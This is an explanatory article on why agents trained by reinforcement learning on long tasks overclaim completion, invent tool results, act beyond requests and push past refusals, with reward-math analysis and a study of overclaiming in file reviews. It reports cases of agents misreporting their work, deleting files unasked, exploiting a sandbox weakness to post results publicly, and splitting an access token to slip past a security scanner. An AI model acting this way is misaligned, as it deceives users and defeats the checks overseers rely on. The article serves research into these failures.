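# Overclaiming, Fabricated Tool Use, Overreach and Persistence in Agents Trained on Long Episodes

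## Long tool-using episodes and the four behaviors

An agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a command-line shell, a web browser or a file editor, and reading what they return. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives scores and shifts toward behavior that scored well. An attempt may include tens or hundreds of tool calls, often with a single score at the end for all of them. Users and researchers have reported four kinds of misbehavior in these agents: claiming work they did not do, inventing tool calls or results, acting beyond the request, and continuing past obstacles that should have stopped them. Whether training on long tasks causes these behaviors is an open question that is hard to settle from outside the companies that do the training.

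### One coding task, from request to grade

Suppose a developer maintains a program that writes invoices. A customer billed on 31 January should pay by the last day of February, but the program prints a due date of 3 March. The developer asks an agent to fix the calculation, check the twelve report templates that rely on it, run the full test suite (small programs that check whether the code works correctly) and report back.

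The agent starts by searching the project for the function that computes due dates, and the search tool returns a file name and the list of templates. This is one turn, meaning a single model output, usually containing a tool call, and the result that comes back. The agent opens the file on the next turn, then runs the tests on the turn after that and sees that 3 of 240 fail. It edits the function and reruns the tests. One of the three now passes, but the other two cannot start because they need a calendar package that is not installed. The agent requests the package from the company's server and is denied access. It then opens five of the templates and stops, reporting in its final message that the due date is correct, 238 tests pass, two could not run because of a missing package, and seven templates remain unchecked.

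All of this, from the request to the final message, is an episode, or one complete attempt at a task. The transcript records every message, tool call and tool result in the episode. Each episode has an interaction budget, which is the maximum number of turns or tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) it may use. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes training a coding agent that ran out of budget in roughly a fifth of episodes, often because it kept re-checking its work and never submitted it. The developers responded by grading the code as it stood when the budget ran out.

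A grader, which can be a program, a model or a person, then scores the episode. For coding tasks it is usually a program. *SWE-Master* gives a patch 1 if it passes every test, both the ones that failed before the repair and the ones that already passed, and 0 otherwise. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, call this all-or-nothing scoring a standard way to train software agents, but object that it gives a nearly correct patch the same score as a useless one. Some developers modify the scoring. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a penalty that grows with each step beyond a threshold, and the *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) combines test results with a second model's verification of the patch.

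In its simplest form, the score is an end-of-episode reward, given only after the last turn. *EPO* (2025) defines the reward for an episode of *T* turns as 0 at every intermediate turn and as 1 for success or 0 for failure at the last turn.

Suppose the grader for the invoice task copies the finished files to a clean machine that has the calendar package and runs the tests, and all of them pass. The episode earns 1, as it would have with any other final message, including one in which the agent claimed to have checked twelve templates. Passing tests are also an imperfect sign of a good repair. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, cites a manual inspection of successful patches on SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software issues. In that inspection, 31.08% of the patches passed only because the tests were too weak to verify them.

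### How the grade changes the model

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text, and the software around it draws from them, so ten attempts at the invoice task produce ten different episodes. Reinforcement learning uses these differences. In the methods that *TRACE* (2026) treats as typical, the developers run several attempts at the same task and compare their scores. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) gives the oldest form of the underlying rule, in which each update makes outputs that led to a high score more probable and outputs that led to a low score less probable, with scores judged relative to a baseline. In the simplest version, the update does not identify which output earned the score, so the search, the edit, the five opened templates and every sentence of the final message become more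 or less probable together.

In single-answer training, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, the model sees one prompt, gives one response and receives one score, and the episode ends. This makes grading easier, because the grader sees everything it is scoring. An agent, by contrast, sees only part of its environment, which changes as it acts. Its outputs are either actions, which fetch information or change the environment, or text, which leaves the environment as it was. The final message is text, so a grader that only runs tests on the finished files doesn't check what the agent told the user. If the grader reads only the message, it has to rely on the agent's own account of its actions.

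Reinforcement learning also differs from training by imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce expert examples. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, acknowledge that imitation teaches formats and correct tool calls well, and most of the training pipelines they survey begin with a little of it. But a model that always practices along an expert's path never sees the consequences of its own mistakes, and it learns nothing directly from tools that fail. Reinforcement learning needs only a task, a reference answer and a reliable way of scoring, so nobody demonstrates what to do when, for instance, a package server denies access. If the reward depends only on the finished files, then whatever the agent did after being denied access becomes more probable whenever the files turn out well.

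### The four behaviors

The four behaviors also divide into faults in what the agent writes (overclaiming and fabricated tool use) and faults in what it does (out-of-scope action and persistence).

Overclaiming means reporting an action or a degree of completion that the agent's own transcript contradicts. In the invoice task, the agent opens five templates and writes that it checked all twelve. This definition follows Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, and is useful because it doesn't depend on the quality of the work. An agent can overclaim even if its patch is flawless, and it doesn't overclaim if it abandons half the job and says so. A bug in the code, such as a new function that mishandles leap years, is an ordinary error rather than overclaiming.

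A closely related behavior is false success, in which the agent claims to have completed a task but the final state of the environment shows that the task failed. This can be just an honest mistake. For example, an agent might run the tests it has, see them pass and report that its repair works. If a hidden test then fails, the report is a false success, even though it agreed with everything in the agent's transcript.

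Fabricated tool use goes further than a bare claim, since the agent invents a tool call, a tool's output or an artifact as evidence of work. For example, the agent's final message might include a test report reading "240 passed" that no run returned. Misreading a real result of 238 as 240 would be an error, not a fabrication. Fabricated tool use and overclaiming often occur together, because an agent usually invents a report to support a claim that it completed the task.

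Overclaiming and fabricated tool use both resemble hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods about the world. Smyth and colleagues distinguish them from hallucination by the evidence needed to check the claim. If an agent writes that 1900 was a leap year, the reader needs a calendar to refute it. If it falsely writes "I checked all twelve templates", the reader needs only the transcript, which the agent also had in its context when it wrote the sentence. This distinction leaves open whether the same process inside the model, the production of plausible text, causes both kinds of falsehood.

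An out-of-scope action is one that the request neither asked for nor permitted. For example, while correcting the due dates, the agent also deletes two old templates that it judges to be unused. The agent means to delete them, which distinguishes this from an ordinary slip, such as removing the wrong file because of a mistyped path. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 Redwood Research essay that Ryan Greenblatt based mainly on his own use of Anthropic's models, lists cases of this kind on difficult tasks, including agents that used access keys or changed settings they should have left alone. Anthropic calls this behavior "overeagerness".

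Persistence is a fault when the agent keeps pursuing the task after an obstacle or refusal at which it should stop or ask. In the example, the package server refuses access, and the agent tries one alternative address after another instead of reporting the refusal. People also want agents to be persistent, and an agent should work through an obstacle such as a failing test. But somebody may have refused a permission on purpose, and the agent seldom has the authority to decide that they were wrong.

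OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from the company's internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Users had told the model to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the instructions for the benchmark it was working on asked for results on GitHub, a public code-hosting site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to keep it off outside networks, and posted the results publicly. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met such restrictions. The episode contains two of the four behaviors, overreach (acting against the users' instructions) and the persistence that made it possible, and the two will often be hard to separate.

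Finally, deliberate deception requires an intention to make someone believe a falsehood, and none of the four definitions includes that intention. An agent can persist openly. In another of OpenAI's cases, a security scanner blocked the model's use of an access token, so the model split the token into fragments to get it past the scanner, and explained in its comments to the user that it was doing so. Intent is harder to judge in overclaiming, because it is much easier to tell from a transcript that a claim was false than why the agent made it. Studies of strategic deception typically give the model a goal to protect or a misdeed to hide, whereas Smyth and colleagues gave their agents neither, and their test checks only whether the reported work took place. Greenblatt has not seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way, but he finds that a model which has just presented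 unfinished work as finished will usually admit the gap at once if he asks whether it followed the full instructions. He takes this as a sign that the model may have known at some level, but says he cannot tell how available that knowledge was when it wrote the report.

### What lies between the request and the final message

In a short exchange, the user sees nearly everything the agent does. After an episode of two hundred turns, the user reads mainly the final message, and the grader may examine only the final state of the files. Most of what the agent did appears only in a transcript that few people will open, so all four behaviors can go unnoticed. A patch that passes its tests doesn't show that the agent never opened the seven templates or that it spent an hour looking for a way around a refusal.

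A failed episode is hardly more informative. *Staying on Task* (2026) gives the example of an agent that fills in a ledger incorrectly. The task score doesn't show whether the agent looked up the wrong terms, dropped an invoice, or shifted every later entry onto the wrong record. Checking the actions one at a time also has limits because, as OpenAI observes of its long-running model, each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved.

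Long tasks also tend to end partly done, which makes the agent's final report more important. On *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of extended computer work, strong agents fully completed between 8 and 20% of tasks but scored between 41 and 54% when partial progress counted. An accurate final message for most such episodes would have to say which part is missing. Smyth and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why agents overclaim instead. On an easy task, an agent can readily do the work and truthfully report it done, but as the task grows longer or more tedious, the work takes more effort while claiming to have done it takes no more. This fits Greenblatt's observation that overselling appears mostly on larger, harder tasks that a program cannot easily check, though size, difficulty and ease of checking vary together in his account and he does not separate their effects.

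Designers can choose what a grader can inspect independently of how often it gives a score. A grader may read the entire transcript and return one number at the end, or it may score every turn without ever comparing the final message with what happened.

### What laboratories publish about training

Examining the training would be the direct way to learn whether long episodes produce these behaviors, but laboratories publish little about how they train the models they sell. OpenAI's system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for o3 and o4-mini describes them as trained with "large-scale reinforcement learning", a phrase that doesn't specify the tasks, the length of the episodes or what the graders could see. The company's account of its long-running model openly describes the failures but doesn't describe the reward. Some developers disclose more, as in the Kwai report,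 but Chen and colleagues caution that even their collection of 1,547 papers under-represents unpublished industrial work.

Much of the causal case therefore rests on indirect evidence. Smyth and colleagues observed how twelve finished models behave, but they state that testing whether training pressure causes overclaiming was beyond the scope of their work. Greenblatt expects that the main cause is poor incentives in reinforcement learning on hard-to-check tasks. Laboratories sometimes offer their own diagnosis. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. Such a diagnosis carries weight because it comes from people who could inspect the training, but outsiders cannot repeat the inspection.

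In open experiments, researchers publish the reward and can change it while holding everything else fixed, which a causal test requires. But they mostly work at a smaller scale than the laboratories do, and often in much simpler environments. *EPO*, for example, trains its agents in two simulated environments, ALFWorld and SciWorld. How well such results apply to a commercial coding agent depends on how closely its training resembles that of the experiments, and the laboratories don't publish the details of their training.

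## What a single reward at the end reinforces

Laboratories keep their rewards private, but the update rules are public, so anyone can calculate what a given reward will reinforce. When an episode gets a single score at the end, training makes a behavior more common if episodes that contain it score higher on average than episodes that don't, whatever the reason.

### From one score to every turn

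Write *τ* for an episode, *R(τ)* for its score and *θ* for the model's adjustable parameters. Training tries to raise *J(θ)*, the average score of the episodes that the model produces, so a developer needs to know how *θ* affects the probability of each episode. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives this step by step. The probability of an episode is a product that contains, for every turn *t*, the model's probability of producing output *a* in situation *s*, and the environment's probability of responding as it did. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms don't depend on *θ*, so they drop out of the gradient (the direction in which a small change of *θ* raises a quantity fastest). What remains is the policy gradient, where "policy" means the model's rule for choosing outputs:

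$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

Here π is the model's probability of an output, and E is an average over episodes. Each term of the sum is the change that would make one turn more probable, and the same *R* multiplies every term. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment, which is deciding how much to reinforce each turn, and ranks this rule as the crudest in use.

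The derivation implies that the update doesn't act on text returned by a real tool, because that text comes from the environment. An invented test report is the model's own output, so if the episode passes, the update makes the report more probable along with everything else the model wrote.

In practice, developers subtract a baseline, such as the average score, from *R* and call the difference the advantage. Subtracting the baseline reduces the noise in the update without changing its average direction.

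### Eight attempts at the invoice task

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method behind much of this training, takes its baseline from other attempts at the same task. *GEAR* (2026) gives the advantage of attempt *k* as

$$A^{(k)}=\frac{R^{(k)}-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

where μ is the mean score of the group, σ is its standard deviation and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every step of the attempt receives this same number.

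Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the invoice task and three pass. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of +1.29 and each failing one gets −0.77. In one of the passing attempts, the agent repaired the function but reported "240 passed" even though it could not run two of the tests. The repair and the invented report both get +1.29. In one of the failing attempts, a slip in the edit broke the program, so the agent gets −0.77 both for finding the right function and for admitting that it had left seven templates unchecked.

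According to *TACO* (2026), GRPO reinforces a tool call whenever the attempt ends correctly, even if the call contributed nothing, and penalizes a good call when a later one spoils the answer. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that failed attempts routinely contain steps almost identical to steps in successful ones.

Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare successes more weight. If only one of the eight attempts passes, its advantage is +2.65, about twice as large as before, and each failure gets −0.38. On hard tasks, training therefore reinforces anything odd in a lone success especially strongly. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect.

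One such update isn't enough to make a model invent reports regularly. If invented reports were equally common in passing and failing attempts, the pushes would cancel over many groups, because three upward pushes of 1.29 balance five downward pushes of 0.77, apart from rounding. Training consistently favors invented reports only if they are more common in passing attempts than in failing ones.

### When a behavior becomes more common

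The exact condition is easiest to derive for a very simple policy, which shows a behavior with probability *p* and otherwise doesn't. A single parameter, the logit, controls *p*, with *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). When the behavior occurs, the gradient of its log-probability is 1 − *p*. When it doesn't occur, the gradient is −*p*. If *R*₁ is the average reward with the behavior and *R*₀ the average reward without it, the average push on the parameter is

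$$p(1-p)R_1+(1-p)(-p)R_0=p(1-p)(R_1-R_0)$$

The sign depends only on whether *R*₁ exceeds *R*₀. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when *p* is one half. It is zero when *p* is zero, because training can't reinforce something the model never tries.

This expression is also the covariance between the behavior and the reward, which measures how much the two vary together. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) prove a similar result for much more complicated models. For any trait that one can read off an output, an update changes the trait's average level by the covariance between the trait and the factor by which the update multiplies each output's probability. Biologists know this as the Price equation, which describes how selection changes the average of a trait in a population. To the extent that the update multiplies probabilities in line with the advantage,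 the change depends on the trait's covariance with reward.

Soubki and Tan's group tested this on a small language model that answered arithmetic questions with four options. The prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the evaluation. When they were right 25% of the time, no better than chance, the effect stayed near zero. The grading was always accurate, and the model learned to copy suggestions because copying earned reward.

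Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, used the covariance to make predictions. Their grader was a reward model, a network trained on people's preferences between responses. They altered how much it favored features such as headers and lists, calculated the covariance between each feature and the change in reward, and fixed their forecasts before running any training. Across 54 runs, the forecasts got the direction right in all 20 cases where they agreed across starting models, and explained 82% of the change. Following a rule set in advance, they excluded two of the eight alterations from the analysis because response length ran out of control.

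The covariance is a less reliable predictor further into training. Wang and colleagues also predicted which alterations would most widen the gap between their grader's scores and those of stronger judges. Their ranking was right over the first 30 steps, but by step 200 it had reversed for their designed alterations. The covariance describes the current model, and training changes the model. Neither experiment used long episodes with tool use, so they support the rule better than they support any particular prediction about agents.

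A single reward at the end reinforces behavior that raises the pass rate, whether or not that behavior is honest. Running the tests before submitting raises the pass rate because it catches mistakes. An invented test report may also raise it, because a grader that reads the message accepts the report as true. Likewise, whether training favors claiming completion or admitting a gap, and retrying after a refusal or stopping, depends on which raises the pass rate more.

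A behavior can also accompany success without affecting it. Agents that finish the work have good reason to write "everything is done", so the sentence correlates with passing even when the grader never reads it. This would be harmless if the model had separate parameters for every situation, because the sentence would become more frequent only as finished work did. But a language model uses the same parameters in every situation, so the habit could spread to unfinished work. *EPO* found that turns are hard to train separately. It weighted early and late turns differently to keep the early ones varied and the late ones settled, but the randomness of both stayed almost the same as without the weights. This is evidence that training some turns affects others, but not that false claims spread from one situation to another.

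Rewards that penalize effort create a more direct incentive. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open-weight model for coding and agent work, includes a penalty that grows with the length of the attempt. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026), the reward is the value of the final medical decision minus a penalty for each request for information. Such penalties discourage waste, but they also discourage any work that the grader can't detect. In the invoice task, opening the remaining seven templates would use tokens without changing any test result. For this check, *R*₁ is therefore lower than *R*₀, so training pushes the agent to skip it. The clinical paper warns of a similar result, in which the agent adopts quick but unreliable procedures, such as committing to a decision after a single question.

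### Small incentives and large runs

The average push can be much smaller than the random variation between episodes. Suppose an agent shows some behavior in 10% of episodes, and passes 35% of the episodes with it and 30% of those without it. The average push per episode is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.0045. The standard deviation of the push across episodes is about √(0.09 × 0.212), or 0.14, where 0.09 is the variance of the behavior and 0.212 is the variance of passing or failing.

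After *N* episodes, the incentive adds up to 0.0045*N*, while the random part grows to only about 0.14 times the square root of *N*. The two are equal after roughly 940 episodes, when the incentive amounts to one standard error. (This assumes the score varies equally with and without the behavior. Without that assumption, the figure is about 1,010.) In a shorter run, luck would influence whether the behavior becomes more common more than the incentive would.

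Writing *r* for the overall pass rate, the required number of episodes is

$$N\approx\frac{r(1-r)}{p(1-p)(R_1-R_0)^2}$$

The number of episodes needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference in reward, so an incentive ten times smaller requires about a hundred times as many. If the behavior raised the pass rate by half a percentage point instead of five, the signal would take about 93,000 episodes to reach one standard error.

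Training runs differ in size by more than that. Each run in the experiment with suggested answers used 12,800 responses (100 updates, 16 questions per update and eight responses per question). Each forecasting run used 102,400. Reflection generated over 100 million attempts in four weeks. The table shows how large the signal from the hypothetical behavior would be, in standard errors, in runs of these sizes.

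| Run | Attempts | Behavior adds 5 points to the pass rate | Behavior adds half a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soubki and colleagues | 12,800 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | 102,400 | 10 | 1 |
| Reflection | over 100 million | over 320 | over 32 |

The larger incentive would stand out in all three runs, but the smaller one only in the last. A small academic experiment that finds no effect therefore doesn't rule one out in a production run. A large run also picks up small advantages from good habits, such as careful testing.

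These illustrative figures assume that *p* and the pass rates stay fixed and that one parameter controls the behavior. In a real run, *p* and the pass rates would change, and the behavior might raise the reward on some tasks and lower it on others. Reflection drew on nearly a million tasks and changed the mixture five times. But a strong incentive can change behavior even in a small run, as it did in the models that learned to follow wrong suggestions.

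### Grader errors and credit errors

Two faults can reinforce a bad turn. The grader may give a bad episode a good score, or it may score the episode correctly and the training method may then spread that score over turns that didn't earn it. Better credit assignment fixes only the second fault, though people often describe both as credit-assignment problems.

The definition of credit shows why. For an action *a* and an alternative *a′*, Zhang defines it as the average difference in score between episodes that continue with each of them from the same state:

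$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau^{a})-R(\tau^{a'})\mid\text{same state}\right]$$

This definition depends on *R*, so any grading error carries over into the credit. Suppose a grader reads the agent's final message and passes 60% of episodes that end with an invented clean test report, but only 30% of those that honestly describe two tests that didn't run. A developer could restore the environment to just before the last turn, try each message thousands of times and measure the credit exactly. The invented report would receive +0.30. Perfect credit assignment would then teach the model to fabricate, probably sooner than GRPO would, because chance differences in earlier turns would no longer obscure the incentive.

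Suppose instead that the grader reads the whole transcript and gives zero to every episode with an invented result, while other episodes pass 30% of the time. If the agent invents results in 10% of episodes, the average push on that behavior is 0.09 × −0.30, or −0.027. GRPO will also penalize the sensible turns in those episodes, but it reinforces similar turns in passing episodes. Because invented results never appear in passing episodes, training would reduce fabrication even though GRPO gives every turn in an episode the same credit.

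Credit errors of this kind mainly add noise, while grader errors change the direction of training. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) models learning as a steady drift toward the action with the higher reward, combined with random motion. In a finite run, that random motion can still lead a model into a bad habit, but nothing about it would lead separately trained models into the same one. If models from several developers share a fault, a shared incentive or similar training data is a more likely explanation than misassigned credit.

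Some cases can be classed as either a grading error or a credit assignment error, depending on what the developer wants the score to measure. *RAGEN* (2025) describes a three-turn attempt at Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, in which the agent wrote incoherent plans but still got the box into place and earned the reward. If the developer only wants solved puzzles, the grade was right but some of the credit went to bad plans, whereas the grade itself was wrong if the developer also wants sound reasoning. To tell which fault occurred, a developer can have someone read the full transcript and decide what score the episode deserved. If that score differs from the grader's, finer credit assignment won't help.

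By this test, many common rewards contain a grader error. Li and colleagues define the outcome-only reward for research agents as a function of the final answer and the reference answer alone, so nothing the agent did along the way can affect it. Reflection goes further on software and terminal tasks by having a second model check each passing attempt for cheating, such as altered tests or hard-coded outputs. Cheating reduces the correctness score to zero. But this judge receives only the final patch, so it can catch dishonest code but not a dishonest account of how the agent tested it.

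In mathematical reasoning, training can reduce flawed reasoning even when the grader checks only the final answer. *FAPO* (2025) found flawed reasoning in 20 to 40% of models' correct answers before training, and the reward treated these answers like any others. The share still fell substantially during training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) offers a mathematical explanation: flawed reasoning has a negative average advantage, but only as long as sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often. This is the same covariance condition as before, here working in the developer's favor.

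Rewarding correct answers favors sound reasoning because bad reasoning tends to produce wrong answers, but this effect disappears when a flawed method earns the same reward. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) points out that a model can guess or retrieve an answer and then write a plausible justification for it, which is a perfect strategy when the reward checks only the answer. An agent's report on its own work is more like that justification than like a mathematical proof. A false statement at the end of an episode doesn't break any code, so a grader that only runs the tests doesn't favor truthful reports the way it favors sound reasoning.

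### Why early turns are hard to credit

Credit errors get worse as episodes get longer. In Zhang's comparison, a solution to a grade-school math problem takes 200 to 800 tokens, while an attempt at a real software issue takes 20 to 100 turns or more and at least 100,000 tokens. Most of those turns are routine. A few, such as the choice of a debugging strategy, determine the result, and often nobody can tell which ones until the episode is over.

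Some methods use discounting to give earlier turns less credit. They multiply the final score by a factor γ, slightly below 1, once for each turn after the action. With γ at 0.99, the first of 100 turns receives 37% of the final score, and the first of 200 receives about 14%. *EPO* sets γ to 1, which avoids this decay but gives every turn the same credit.

A different approach trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the final score after each turn. If the prediction falls sharply after turn 3, then turn 3 was probably a mistake. A common formula, generalized advantage estimation, scores each turn by adding up the later changes in the prediction, with a change *l* turns later multiplied by (γλ)^*l*, where λ is a second factor no greater than 1. With γλ at 0.95, a change 50 turns later counts for 8% and a change 100 turns later for 0.6%. This matters little if the critic is accurate,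 since its prediction changes as soon as the decisive mistake occurs. But a poor critic's prediction may change only when the final score arrives, and almost none of that correction reaches the opening turns.

GRPO has no critic and judges every turn in an attempt by comparing the attempt's final score with the group's average for the task. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) argues that this kind of comparison can work for single answers but becomes inaccurate over long episodes with tools. By turn 60, one attempt at the invoice task may be nearly finished while another has corrupted the project files. A sensible step in the second attempt still gets a negative advantage, because the comparison doesn't account for how poor the agent's prospects already were.

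Longer episodes also add noise. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) describes the sum of gradients over an episode as a random walk, whose spread increases with every step, and the final score multiplies the whole sum. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) derives, under stated assumptions, a variance roughly proportional to the number of turns. The practical effect is less certain. Zhang estimates that the signal for each action is about a hundred times worse over 100 turns than in a single-turn task, but elsewhere writes, more safely, that no universal multiplier exists, because the variance also depends on the baseline and on how the turns' gradients relate to each other.

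*h1* (2025) gives an exact result for the special case of a chain in which every step must be correct. The signal-to-noise ratio for one step is roughly proportional to the number of attempts times the probability that the whole chain succeeds. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a 20-step chain succeeds 36% of the time and a 100-step chain 0.6%, so the longer chain needs about sixty times as many attempts for an equally clear signal. The problem is less severe for real agents because they can often recover from a bad step.

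More attempts can average out noise, but they can't supply information that nobody recorded. Zhang proves this with an example in which a hidden condition of the environment determines which of two actions the agent takes, and every episode earns a score of 1. The transcripts never show what the other action would have earned under the same condition. The first action might succeed under either condition and the second under only one, or the reverse, so even the sign of the credit is unknown. Researchers have developed many methods for dividing credit more finely, but to measure it directly they would have to restore the environment to the same state and try both actions. That is often impractical for an agent working with live websites and servers, where a page may have changed or a request may time out on the second visit.

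## Measuring overclaimed completion

Detecting an overclaim requires only the agent's final message and a record of what it did, so it is easier than measuring the credit for a single turn. Estimating how often agents overclaim is harder, and published rates range from under 2% to over 80%, largely because researchers have counted different things.

### From a final message to a verdict

Suppose the agent in the invoice task says in its final message that the due date is correct, that all 240 tests pass and that it checked all twelve templates. A reviewer first lists the agent's claims about finished work, leaving out plans and openly labeled guesses. This message contains three.

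The reviewer then looks for a record that can settle each claim. The transcript contradicts the claim about the templates, since the agent opened only five, and the claim about the tests, since the last run ended with 238 passes and two tests that could not start. The transcript can't settle whether the due date is correct, because it shows only the dates the agent tried. The reviewer has to run the program to find out whether it handles others.

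Next, the reviewer classifies how the agent handled each gap in its message. The agent can admit that it left seven templates unopened, say nothing about them, or claim to have opened them. A closing line such as "let me know if anything looks off" isn't an admission, because the user still doesn't know that seven templates need checking. The reviewer should also read any written report the agent saved, since it may mention the gap.

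Finally, the reviewer needs to choose a denominator. Dividing the number of misleading messages by all episodes shows how often users are misinformed. Dividing by unfinished episodes shows how often the agent misleads users when it hasn't finished the task. For a user who has just read "all done", the relevant figure is the share of such claims that are false.

### Checking the transcript or the end state

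Checking an agent's claims against the transcript measures overclaiming, while checking them against the final state of the environment measures false success. The transcript is the better record when a task has no agreed right answer, as in a code review, or when the question is whether the agent misreported something it could have known. But the transcript can only show that the agent received a file's contents, not that it took them into account.

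An end-state check requires someone to define success in advance, preferably in a form the agent never sees. It can catch a broken repair that looks fine in the transcript. However, it can't distinguish a false report from an honest mistake, and it misses false statements about the process whenever the result is good. A reviewer with both can use the end state to find failures and the transcript to see whether the agent had evidence of them.

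### File reviews with unopened files

OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues' test suite, relies on the transcript. In its five scenarios, an agent audits the security of a billing service, reviews an infrastructure configuration, decides whether a payments service is ready for release, vets a collection of mathematical proofs, and plans a software team's work from its backlog. Each scenario involves 100 to 519 files and ends with the agent writing a one-page brief, which must also explain how it scoped its review. Nothing is broken or missing, and the files fit within the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of every proprietary model tested.

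Twelve models attempted each scenario 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three scenarios involving code. This produced 1,140 episodes. The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own command-line programs, so the results reflect products that people use.

A program measures coverage by finding the lines that appear in only one file and counting a file as touched if even one of its unique lines appears in a tool result, which is a lenient standard. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, then reads the agent's message and saved report alongside a list of the touched and untouched files, and classifies the disclosure. Because the program supplies this list, the model doesn't have to reconstruct the agent's actions from a long transcript.

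In 774 of the 1,140 episodes (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched. It admitted this in 152 of them, said nothing in 213 and falsely claimed a full review in 409. In one of the false claims, Claude Sonnet 5 touched only one of 240 proofs but reported reading all 240 in full. In one of the silent cases, GPT-5.6-terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service but did not mention that it never opened 85 of them. In one of the admissions, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and described a group of 113 unread ones as the main gap in its report.

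Smyth and colleagues count both silence and false claims as misleading, which gives 622 misleading episodes. That is 80.4% of incomplete episodes, which is their headline figure, and 54.6% of all episodes.

| | Of all 1,140 episodes | Of the 774 incomplete episodes |
|---|---|---|
| False claim of a full review (409) | 35.9% | 52.8% |
| False claim or silence about the gap (622) | 54.6% | 80.4% |

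The table doesn't show how often a claim of full coverage was false, which is the figure that matters to a user who has just read one, but its counts give a lower limit. Agents touched every file in only 366 episodes, so at most 366 could have ended with a true claim, while 409 ended with a false one. In these scenarios, a claim of full coverage was therefore false at least 53% of the time.

Whether silence counts as overclaiming can also reverse a ranking. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a full review in 8 of its 100 episodes, against 36 for Claude Opus 5. But Grok also didn't mention that its review was incomplete in 54 episodes, which Opus never did, so Grok misled the user more often overall. A strict definition of overclaiming requires a false statement and so excludes silence, but the difference may not matter to a user who goes on to merge unreviewed code.

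Because a model classifies disclosure, Smyth's team repeated the classification eight times for every incomplete episode. All eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases, and most disagreements were about whether a message omitted the unfinished work or made a false claim about it. This shows that the model's verdicts are consistent, but not that they are correct.

### Delegation and missed defects

Smyth and colleagues also tested whether dividing the work would help. In 600 episodes, they required six of the models to hand parts of the review to subagents, helper agents that each work on a piece and report back. In another 600, they prohibited delegation. Delegation cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

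Across all 600 episodes in each condition, delegation lowered the misleading share from 46% to 30.5%. But users who received an incomplete review were less likely to learn that it was incomplete. The conditional rate rose because reports more often failed to mention that the review was incomplete, while false claims of a full review became less common by both measures.

A lead agent may know only what its subagents reported, and Smyth's team notes that Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on such reports without verifying them. But the higher conditional rate doesn't prove that delegation makes an agent less candid, because the two groups of incomplete reviews aren't directly comparable. With delegation, the agent may have completed many of the reviews whose gaps it would otherwise have admitted.

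Each scenario contained one to four planted defects, such as an API that returned customers' full card numbers, to test whether the unread files mattered. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. The unread evidence explains most of this difference, and the false claim itself presumably didn't cause the misses. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had reached them and 1.8% of the time when it hadn't.

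Agents that admitted a gap missed an even higher share of the defects (76.8%), partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were hardest to spot. But their users knew that the review was incomplete, while users who received a false claim had no reason to look again.

The coverage check also misses some false claims. When Smyth's team gave a model one of the defective proofs by itself, the model sometimes approved it after silently restating the bad step in its correct form. It also stated that every step had a justification, although the defective step was the only one without any. OverclaimBench would not record an overclaim here because the file counts as touched. Likewise, among episodes that touched every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines.

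### How far the OverclaimBench rates apply

The study's design partly explains the high rates. Smyth and colleagues used large collections of files and scattered the evidence for each defect, and they acknowledge that simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behavior. They refined the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker. They also asked every agent for a scope statement, which an ordinary user might never do, and this gave each agent an opportunity to misdescribe its coverage.

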